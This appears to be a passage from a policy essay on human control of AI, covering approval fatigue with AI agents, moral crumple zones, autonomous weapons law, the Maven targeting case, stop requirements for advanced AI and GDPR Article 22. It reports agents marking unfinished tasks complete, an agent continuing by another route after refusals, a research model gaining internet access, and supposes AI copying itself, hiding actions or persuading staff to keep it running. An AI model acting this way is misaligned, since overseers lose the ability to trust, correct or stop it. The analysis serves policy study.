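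Approval prompts also tire people. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions went through automatically, typically because users had turned on a mode that allows everything and spares them hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a short script does not show what the script's code will do. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey, software practitioners said they gave up reviewing such information because they were tired or short of time. Repeated approval is therefore weak evidence of trust, which is a problem for tools that use past approvals to decide what to allow in future. One interviewee refused several requests,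 saw the agent continue in another way, and could not tell whether it was still keeping to the limit.

Emergency measures have their own weaknesses. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a switch that shuts an agent down after certain events works only if someone has specified those events in advance, and agents often act in situations nobody foresaw. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once the agent has paid a bill or sent a letter.

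Baum and colleagues conclude that people must exercise much of their control before the agent starts. The principal, meaning the person for whom the agent acts, writes down four things:

- the purposes of the task, and which come first if they conflict;
- the limits on the actions, tools and data that the agent may use;
- the considerations that should guide it where the rules run out, such as the group leader's commitment to her students;
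- the conditions under which it must stop and hand the matter back to her.

Training should make the agent responsive to these instructions, and separate software should enforce the limits even if the training fails. The principal then inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions for the next round. She can still intervene while the agent works, but mainly when a condition she has set is met.

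This proposal moves control from individual decisions to the running system, and it also affects the choice of whether to use the system at all. Baum and colleagues set three conditions: the principal must be able to express her reasons in a form the agent can use, check its conduct against them, and change them with reliable effect. They think current agents probably do not meet these conditions in any demanding sense. If so, they want organisations to postpone using high-risk agents that cannot be overseen effectively in another way.

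Experimental evidence suggests that people are not good at setting limits in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants set rules for an agent that then worked through a simulated day. The rules blocked less overreach than either of two alternatives, though only the difference from case-by-case approval was statistically reliable. Of the 140 rules, 26 settled a decision in advance, and the other 114 required the agent to ask. When it asked, people mostly said yes. Users had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and the other 15 had run automatically. The result is stronger evidence against leaving limits to individual users than against limits as such. An employer or a regulator could set firmer limits, although a general rule will fit some tasks badly.

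Another objection is that an agent can respect every permission and still go beyond its task, as *Let the Agent Do It?* reports. Baum and colleagues therefore want instructions to include purposes and considerations as well as limits. But software can block access to a folder far more reliably than it can enforce a commitment to students. Instructions can also be hard to revise. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few let users edit or revoke permissions already granted, though most of the commercial agents it examined did.

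Baum and colleagues raise further doubts themselves. Written instructions and regular inspections can become a ritual that satisfies an auditor but changes nothing. Inspection takes time that a busy principal may not have. It also needs accurate records, and agents in one test they cite reported unfinished tasks as complete. Their account of responsibility covers only a single human principal and does not yet extend to institutions. This is a serious gap for lawmakers, because companies and public bodies are likely to run many of the agents the law has to deal with.

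### The moral crumple zone

According to Baum and colleagues, the principal must answer for harm within her area of responsibility even if her instructions were reasonable and she could not have foreseen the harm. They mean that she owes an explanation, not that she deserves blame, but people easily confuse the two after an accident.

Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation. Less than two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, a newspaper blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made mistakes, but the control room did not show them the water level, and the plant's managers had tolerated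 a recurring blockage for weeks.

In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber's system also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking when the car was in self-driving mode. The local police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault, and when Elish wrote, the safety driver faced a possible charge of vehicular manslaughter. The driver had been looking down shortly before the crash, perhaps at her phone. Elish questions whether it was reasonable to give anyone the job of watching a car drive itself and taking over in an instant, but does not claim that the driver was blameless.

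Certification rules can make this outcome almost automatic. Under the American rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. In 2009, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 had to take over suddenly and failed to correct a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Pilots lose practice when automation does most of the flying, and no certificate covered how the crew and the automation worked together. Because the autopilot had met its standard, the failure could only be attributed to the pilots under these rules.

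Blame does not always fall on the human operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the public heard of it, months of investigation had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, and she writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. Her cases therefore do not show how often courts hold the wrong person responsible.

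A statute that merely requires a human to approve each decision guarantees that there will be someone to blame, even if she could not have prevented what went wrong. A better draft would put the main duties on the organisations that can make control possible. The provider can design displays that people understand and controls that work, and the deployer can give its staff enough time, training and authority. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible when they lack adequate control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

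Having an overseer should also not reduce the provider's duties. Baum and colleagues argue that a principal and a provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm, because adding one responsible person does not reduce the responsibility of the others. They leave open who should pay compensation. Certification could test the person and the machine together, with realistic workloads and handovers.

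The overseer should still have some duties, because without them she would have little reason to look closely. A statute could make her answerable for ignoring a warning that she had the time and training to understand. To apply such a rule fairly, a court would need records of what the system showed her, how long she had, and whether her employer let her say no.

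## Which AI systems the human control principle rules out

Better displays, training and working hours help only if someone can control the system. Some systems may be impossible to control, or control may come too late to matter. Chesterman therefore holds that the human control principle requires limits on the kinds of AI system that people may develop. The two main candidates for such limits are weapons that select and attack people without a human decision, and advanced AI that people might be unable to stop or correct.

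### Weapons that choose whom to attack

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person activates it. Its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and it strikes when the reading matches a general target profile. The user therefore does not choose the particular target or the exact time and place of the strike. Such a weapon need not contain any AI. Landmines and some defensive guns that fire at incoming missiles fit the definition, but a drone that steers itself towards a target its pilot has picked does not.

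The moral case against autonomous weapons starts from the idea that a person must answer for every deliberate killing. A soldier can explain why he fired, or stand trial for it, but a machine cannot. The officer who launched the machine can explain that decision, but not why the machine killed a particular person, because he did not choose the target.

Gunners who shell a set of map coordinates, like people who use a weapon that searches a wide area for hours, often don't know whom they will hit. But the gunners choose the place and the moment, and they can try to find out who is there. Users of the searching weapon give up much of that choice. The difference is one of degree, so the size of the area and the length of the search matter morally.

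Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, a 2019 essay on human control over weapons, add two arguments about law and one about dignity:

- Machines could not follow the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would harm them excessively.
- If a machine did something that would be a war crime for a soldier, perhaps nobody could be convicted. The operator, the commander and the manufacturer could each plead a limited role, and prosecutors might be unable to prove the intent or knowledge that the crime requires.
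- A person whom a machine attacks has no chance to appeal to the humanity of someone on the other side.

Better technology weakens the first argument. New legislation could narrow the responsibility gap in the second, for instance by making commanders liable for whatever their weapons do. Only the argument from dignity, like Chesterman's moral reason for human control, would be just as strong against a machine that never made a mistake.

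The main objection to a ban on autonomous weapons is that machines might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do, a possibility Chesterman accepts. If they did, a ban would lead to deaths that its supporters would have to defend. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) replies that promoters of new weapons often promise more humane warfare, but that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation. That is a good reason to distrust the promise, but it does not compare autonomous weapons with soldiers in the same situation.

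The ICRC's better reply is that a fighter who was a lawful target when the weapon was activated may be wounded or trying to surrender by the time it finds him, and a general target profile accounts poorly for such changes. A more capable machine might recognise the surrender, but the ICRC reads the law as requiring humans to judge whether an attack is lawful, so that ability would not be enough.

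Machines could provide some of the humanitarian benefit without making the decision to kill. Software could be allowed to cancel an attack that a person has ordered, for example when it detects a child near the target, but not to start one. People who think machines will make fewer mistakes should welcome such a veto, and a person would still be answerable for every death. It would not satisfy armed forces that want autonomous weapons because they are fast or because they can operate when an enemy jams the radio link to an operator.

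### How far a ban would reach

The ICRC proposes banning only two kinds of autonomous weapons, those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the second kind as weapons that a person can set off by being present, coming close or touching them, or that use any other target profile representing people.

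The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons, but only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects can stop being lawful targets before the weapon strikes. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning, for example, but could later be full of commuters. The ICRC would also limit the area, duration and scale of an operation, prohibit use where civilians are present, and require a supervisor who can intervene and deactivate the weapon. Most militaries already use such weapons largely in this way, though the ICRC sees them loosening these constraints.

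Amoroso and Tamburrini draw the line by the amount of human control instead. They adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses one.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
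5. A program selects and attacks without any human involvement after activation.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2 unless states agree on a written exception. Level 4 could be enough for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets and shells. Level 3 could be enough when planners have already chosen the target and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. Level 3 would be the minimum for a weapon aimed at people in a controlled area without civilians, such as a robot sentry on the border between the two Koreas.

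The two proposals agree on Iron Dome and on the sentry, which neither would let fire at people on its own. They differ over a tank with soldiers inside. The ICRC would let a supervised weapon attack it autonomously, because a tank's status as a military object does not change. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat an inhabited target like a person and would require human approval. The moral argument favours their view, since the crew would die just as a foot soldier would. The ICRC's position comes from a legal concern about targets whose status can change, and armed forces would probably accept it more easily.

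### Treaty talks and US policy

Humanitarian law already restricts autonomous weapons by prohibiting any weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military target, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC concludes that a weapon too opaque for its user to predict is already unlawful, and it especially doubts the lawfulness of weapons that keep learning after activation. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although states have discussed one for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That convention has separate protocols for particular weapons, including one that banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread.

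In August 2026, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", as The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reported. The more modest draft before the convention's expert group that month prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and required human judgement and control. It did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and its drafters had removed an earlier provision limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC asked for both the ban and the limit but accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations.

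The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without starting those negotiations. It gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether the result should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia contended that existing law already covers the technology. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus.

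Most of the changes to the wording came in the last hours of the talks. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on the final day, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three.

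The Swiss president of the conference defended the result as a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted it. The mandate commits states to drafting a text but leaves each of them with a veto. Nothing in Geneva suggested that the United States or Russia will accept binding limits by 2028. Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty must now negotiate it outside the conference. States did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but neither the United States nor Russia has joined the resulting treaty.

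The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive is not a ban, though it is often mistaken for one. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the previous version, pointed out that the policy neither prohibits autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision again left "appropriate levels" undefined.

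The directive relies mainly on testing and on two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before the weapon reaches the troops. The deputy secretary of defence may waive either review if the military need is urgent, Breaking Defense reported. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive as part of a push to adopt AI faster, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the defence secretary that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. In September 2026 the secretary announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare, according to Oliverio's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

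Congress may turn parts of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill stresses human judgement but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would forbid the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and from planning attacks with AI without appropriate levels of human judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not explain what that judgement would look like. A related U.S. Senate (2026) text would require operators to keep a way to disengage or deactivate military AI that behaves in unintended or illegal ways.

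### The Iran strikes as a test

All of these rules assume that a human decision to attack differs in substance from a machine's, which is doubtful if the human merely approves what software has proposed. Chesterman shares this doubt but does not conclude that a ban is pointless. He wants the person to know that she will be held accountable for the decision. Knowing this may make her more careful, but it doesn't give her more time or information. Without those, she may end up in Elish's moral crumple zone, blamed for a decision she had little control over.

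The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether people properly review the targets they approve. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. A single officer could hardly have examined each target in that time. But ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes for each, and planners may have chosen many of the targets weeks before. The rate is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that people approved the targets without properly reviewing them.

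One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The company's head, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

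These accounts can all be true. A person may have approved the strike, the software may have worked as designed, and both may have relied on an old record of what the building was. If so, the case falls under Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for targets planners chose in advance, where the operator only has to check that nothing has changed. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Until it does, outsiders cannot check who approved the strike, what that person saw, or how long they had to decide.

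A ban on autonomous weapons would probably not have applied to Maven. The ICRC's definition leaves out software that helps people choose targets, and the American directive exempts autonomous systems that are not weapons. The Senate bill comes closer because it covers the planning of attacks, but its test of "appropriate" judgement is as vague as the directive's. A rule covering systems like Maven would have to regulate how people approve targets. It could require a recent check of what is at the target, a minimum time for review when no troops are in immediate danger, and a record of what the reviewer saw and which proposals she rejected. Commanders would object that this slows them down, and in some battles people would die because of the delay. That objection is much weaker when the target is a building that planners listed long before the strike.

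### Advanced AI that people might be unable to stop

The objection to autonomous weapons is that they act without a human decision, while the fear about advanced AI is that it might keep acting after people have decided it should stop. Such a system might copy itself to other computers, conceal what it is doing, or persuade staff to leave it running. Courts and companies normally make products safer after accidents, but that method would fail if the system's first accident did great damage that could not be reversed.

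Chesterman applies the precautionary principle here, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off precautions against serious harm. He thinks general AI that acts against its makers is the only common example in AI policy that properly fits the principle. The harm from driverless cars is well understood and comparable with the harm from human drivers, while the objection to autonomous weapons is moral and does not depend on uncertainty. Critics reply that precautions can also do harm, for example by delaying a useful medicine, so the principle alone is not enough to determine how strict a limit should be.

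In 2023, Chesterman thought general AI was remote enough that stopping well short of it would be excessive, but he said measures such as a kill switch should become mandatory if the path to it became clearer. By 2026, containing the strongest models had become a practical problem. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

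It is harder to define which AI systems a limit should cover than which weapons. Lawmakers could use the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but does not show whether anyone can stop the trained system. They could use dangerous abilities found in testing, though tests may miss some. Ability alone is also a poor guide, since a chess program that beats every human is not dangerous. The human control principle suggests that, above some level of general capability, developers may not run a system unless they can show that people are able to stop and correct it.

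A ban on development would give the most complete protection against loss of control, because the system would never be built. Chesterman compares such a ban to the restrictions on biological and chemical weapons, but sees several problems. A ban in one country may move the research to another, as American limits on stem cell research in 2001 mainly left American scientists behind. Attempts to contain general AI might also provoke the danger they are meant to avert. He therefore considers a ban by one state ineffective without a treaty and a body to administer it. When he wrote, no major jurisdiction had imposed a ban, and a March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest language models seemed unlikely to stop their development. Judging by the Geneva talks, a treaty could be slow, although states could choose a forum where no single government has a veto.

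A less drastic option is to require approval before release, as the MONITOR Act, a bill by Senator Adam Schiff, would do for advanced models in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the publication Transformer, describes it as one of three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Requiring approval moves the burden of proof to the developer and suits dangers that come from customers, such as someone using a model to plan an attack. It is less suited to loss of control, because a model can cause trouble before anyone asks to release it. For example, OpenAI's research model gained its internet access inside the company.

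The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would intervene earlier by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would need 18 months to start, a long time when the strongest models change every few months. Evaluators inside a company may also come to depend on its staff for information, so they would need a right to see records and run their own tests.

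A duty to keep a working stop function interferes least with research. According to OpenAI, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, so an agent that acted once a second would take at most 35 more actions. This excludes the time that staff need to notice a problem and decide to act. Stopping the output also does not recall an email that was already sent or delete a copy on someone else's computer.

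To fill these gaps, a legal duty should apply during training and internal use as well as after release. The halt mechanism should be separate from the model so that the model cannot alter it, and someone on duty should be able to order a halt without the sales department's approval. Outside inspectors should watch unannounced drills, although a sufficiently capable system might comply in a drill and resist later. Developers should also have to show separately that they can correct a model, because a developer that can halt a model may still not know how to remove the behaviour that made the halt necessary.

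As a side effect, a strict stop requirement would prohibit developers from openly publishing the weights of any model it covers. Weights are the internal numbers that let anyone run a copy of a model, and once others have downloaded them, the developer cannot stop those copies. This would significantly hurt researchers and small firms that rely on open models, which is a strong reason to set the capability threshold high.

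The EU AI Act already requires a way to interrupt high-risk systems, but it defines high risk mainly by use, such as hiring or policing, and not by whether a system might resist being stopped. A stop function would be most effective as a condition for running advanced AI at all. A developer that could not demonstrate one would have to keep the system switched off, and requiring a regulator's approval would ensure that someone outside the company checked the demonstration. This amounts to a ban that ends when the developer can prove control. It is easier to defend than a permanent ban, but it depends on tests good enough to justify switching the system on.

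### Bans that protect people's freedom

Some prohibitions that look similar have a different basis. The EU AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour or character and treats them badly as a result, for instance in an unrelated part of life. It also bans AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause them significant harm. Chesterman discusses both bans, which were already in the draft Act, under the heading of red lines, along with the ban on lethal decisions by AI.

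A duty to keep machines under human control does not rule out social scoring or the exploitation of vulnerable people. A city could lower residents' scores for attending protests and then refuse them housing, even if its officials fully understood the program, reviewed every score, could switch it off at any time and answered for it to the mayor. Their control would make the system more effective at intimidating people. Similarly, a gambling company may have full control of a program that detects when addicts are most vulnerable.

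These systems can be said to take away the residents' and the gamblers' control over their own lives, but that is different from human control over a machine, and protecting one may do nothing for the other. The European ethics guidelines put both under one heading, "human agency and oversight", which encourages readers to treat them as the same. If a statute treated the ban on social scoring as a human control rule, the city could argue that it complies because a trained official signs every score, a defence it would not have if the ban were based on the residents' freedom.

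## Which decisions about people may not be left to AI

Unlike the limits on weapons and advanced AI, which apply to kinds of machine, other limits forbid officials and companies to hand over certain decisions to any machine, however harmless. A welfare office could break such a rule by using a spreadsheet to make one of these decisions. For public bodies, these limits follow from Chesterman's political reason for human control, that an office-holder must answer for each use of public power even if a program would make better decisions.

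### An AI judge that makes fewer mistakes

Suppose a housing court hears 1,000 eviction cases a year. Its judges decide 100 of them wrongly, and a program given the same files decides only 60 wrongly. Keeping the judges then results in 40 more wrong judgments a year, some of which leave a family homeless.

Accountability alone does not obviously justify that cost, because constitutions deliberately make judges hard to hold to account. Voters can remove a minister, but in most democracies nobody may dismiss a judge for an unpopular ruling or an honest mistake. Judges are accountable in a narrower way, in that they hear both sides in public, sign their reasons, and know that a higher court may overturn their rulings. A program could do part of this, since it can print reasons and a human court could hear appeals.

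A better argument against letting a program decide court cases is that it would concentrate control over the rulings. A ministry that wanted to favour landlords would have to win over dozens of judges, appointed at different times and protected from dismissal. If a program decided the cases, the ministry or the company that maintains the software could change every ruling at once by adjusting a setting, even if the program had made few errors the year before.

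The error rates are also less reliable than they look. Testers can check a finding on unpaid rent against bank statements. But if the law lets a judge delay an eviction because of hardship, no record shows the correct delay, so testers have to use other judges' opinions as the right answer. A program trained on past rulings will do well in such a test even if those rulings were too harsh.

None of this makes the 40 mistakes acceptable. The court could avoid many of them by letting a judge decide first and sending the file to a second judge whenever the program disagrees. That costs more than using either the judges or the program alone, and a state that cannot pay for it has to choose between them. Italy chose judges in its AI law of September 2025, which reserves for them the interpretation of the law, the assessment of facts and evidence, and the ruling itself.

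The argument from public power does not apply to private firms, because their decision-makers, such as loan officers, are not elected. The case for limiting firms' use of AI depends on the position of the person being judged. A program considers only the data its designers chose, so an applicant cannot tell it that she missed three payments because she was in hospital. If most lenders buy the same score, other banks will refuse her too. These are good reasons to give her a hearing and a way to correct mistakes, but weaker reasons to require that a person make the initial decision. European data protection law nevertheless applies the same rule to officials and firms.

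### From a French law to the GDPR

The rule began in France, where a plan to link government files on citizens through one identification number caused a public outcry in 1974. Under the data protection law that followed in January 1978, a court ruling that assessed someone's conduct could not be based even partly on an automated profile of that person's character. An administrative body or a company could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for its decision.

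Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea to the rest of the Union but dropped the stricter treatment of courts. It gave people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. In explaining the draft in 1992, the European Commission worried that a human decision-maker may give a machine's result too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate responsibility.

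The word "solely" is a poor fit for the worry that officials will defer to machines, since an official who defers still takes part in the decision. In a January 2014 case about credit scores, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the national version of the rule did not apply if a score only prepared a decision that a person still had to make.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018, and the rule moved to Article 22. It applies when three things are true:

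- An organisation takes a decision about an individual.
- It bases the decision solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone or predict her behaviour.
- The decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention.

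Such decisions are still lawful if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises them. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let her obtain human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. In the third, the law itself must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

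Article 22 therefore reserves hardly any decisions outright for humans. A bank may automate its loan decisions with its customers' explicit consent, provided rejected applicants can have a person review the rejection. A parliament may go further and automate tax or welfare decisions by statute, although the argument from accountability is strongest there.

The human intervention has to be real. European data protection authorities said in guidelines finalised in 2018 that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. An appeal court in Amsterdam applied a similar test to Uber in 2023. Drivers had lost their accounts after software flagged them for fraud, and the court found that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic role in the decisions.

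### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the meaning of "decision" on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. A German woman had been refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her and how it had scored her, it gave her the score and a general outline of the method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA also argued that it made no decisions, because it only supplied the score and the lender decided how to use it.

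The court rejected this argument. It read the word "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The calculation was plainly profiling, and no person took part in it. The score also affected the applicant, since the German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is low. The score was therefore itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract.

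The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the applicant could not demand from SCHUFA the special information that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. SCHUFA had this information, and the lender generally could not provide it. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

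The SCHUFA ruling makes token human sign-off much less useful as a way around Article 22. On the German court's 2014 reading, a loan officer who had ninety seconds to sign off each score could take the whole process outside the rule with her signature. After SCHUFA, the rule applies when the agency calculates the score, regardless of what the officer signs later.

The court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". A lender that refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off clearly meets the test, but one that combines the score with income, savings and an interview may not. Even if a lender's decisions usually match the scores, a regulator would still need to know what else its staff considered and what they did when other evidence conflicted with the score.

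The test also makes SCHUFA's duties depend on how each bank uses its score, which SCHUFA can neither control nor see. The court did not address a bank that builds its own model and has a clerk approve the results. Treating that bank more leniently would be odd, since lenders could then escape the rule by moving the scoring in-house. But to apply the rule to that bank, a court would probably have to ask whether the clerk played a real part in the decision.

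Credit scoring remains possible under the exceptions. Germany had a statutory provision on scoring that might have counted as an authorising law, but the Court of Justice seriously doubted that it complied with the GDPR and left the German court to decide.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, likewise objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

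The proposal kept the three permitted situations, so the new structure might have changed little by itself. The change to the contract exception mattered more. Data protection authorities had read "necessary" strictly, so a company could not rely on the exception if a less intrusive method would work equally well. Under the proposal, it would no longer matter whether a person could have made the decision. A lender must always decide whether to lend, so it could use this exception for almost any loan without asking for consent.

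The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, first removed the amendment. In March 2026, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed its absence from the first compromise draft. But the amendment returned in a milder form a month later. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, describes a second draft that keeps the prohibition and its exceptions in the article but restores the Commission's reading of "necessary" in recital 38, part of the explanatory preamble.

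A June draft from the Council of the EU (2026) kept that recital and made it more explicit: the fact that a human could also take the decision "does not prevent" an organisation from automating it. The one limit the draft adds is that, if several automated methods would work equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive. It no longer has to compare these methods with a human decision.

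A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret articles, and this one would settle a disputed point in favour of automation. Although rejected applicants would keep their right to human intervention, more people would get a machine's decision first and have to ask for a person afterwards. Those who do not know they can ask might never have a person consider their case.

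None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February. Negotiations on a final text can start only after that. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Until the two sides agree, Article 22, which has applied since 2018, continues to apply with the broad reading from SCHUFA.

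### Rules for public bodies

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, developed a rule for public decisions from a dispute over teachers' assignments. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign thousands of teachers to posts. Some had to move to distant provinces although posts nearer their homes had gone to lower-ranked colleagues, and nobody could explain why.

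In December 2019 the court set three conditions for such systems. People must be able to know and understand the algorithm, it must not discriminate, and it may not be the only basis for the decision. Under the last condition, usually called non-exclusivity, a person must be involved who can check, confirm or refute the automated result. The court derived it from Article 22 but treated it as a general principle of public decision-making. Italy's 2023 public procurement code includes it for automated procurement decisions.

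The Council of State was not hostile to automation. Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* recounts that Italian courts regard algorithms as a legitimate way to make administration more efficient, which they connect to the constitutional principle of sound administration. The weak point of non-exclusivity is the phrase "capable of". The teachers needed someone to examine their postings, but a ministry could argue that it complies because an official is able to refute a result, even if no official ever looks at one.

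Other European laws restrict automation by the type of decision instead. Conticelli reports that Catalonia and Andalusia allow full automation only where the authority has no discretion, such as when it applies a formula or checks fixed requirements. German administrative law has had a similar condition since 2017 and also requires a legal provision that permits the automation. The distinction is sensible. If a statute grants a payment to every parent of a child under three, the legislature has already made the decision and the software only looks up a birth date. But a statute that grants help in cases of "exceptional hardship" still requires somebody to decide what that means for a particular family.

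Even when the criteria are fixed, a person is still needed because the facts can be wrong. In one of Conticelli's hypothetical cases, based on events in the Netherlands, a restaurant owner applies for pandemic aid on a government website. She reaches a page that lists her as ineligible without giving reasons, and she cannot correct the form. An office later informs her that the page was a formal refusal. She may have made a typing error, but she has no way to find out.

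It isn't always clear that an automated refusal is a decision that a court can review. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a letter stating that a lump sum would settle his debt, including interest. The tax office said that an official had generated the letter from a template by mistake. A majority of the appeal judges held that there was no decision on the interest because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one. If courts took this approach to automated refusals, people whose cases no official had considered could have no decision to challenge. A statute can prevent this by treating the program's output as the decision of a named office-holder.

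Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets stricter requirements for systems whose decisions have more serious effects. Before a federal department uses a system, it must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels, from brief and reversible effects at level I to irreversible ones at level IV. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specified points and a person must make the final decision. Requirements for outside review and staff training also increase with the level, and more senior officials must approve the system.

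The directive covers tools that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. It has no equivalent of the word "solely", so a department cannot avoid its duties by having an official sign the decision. However, the directive is an internal government policy and does not bind private companies. Each department also answers the questionnaire about its own system, so an official who wants to avoid the level III duties has a reason to describe the effects as reversible.

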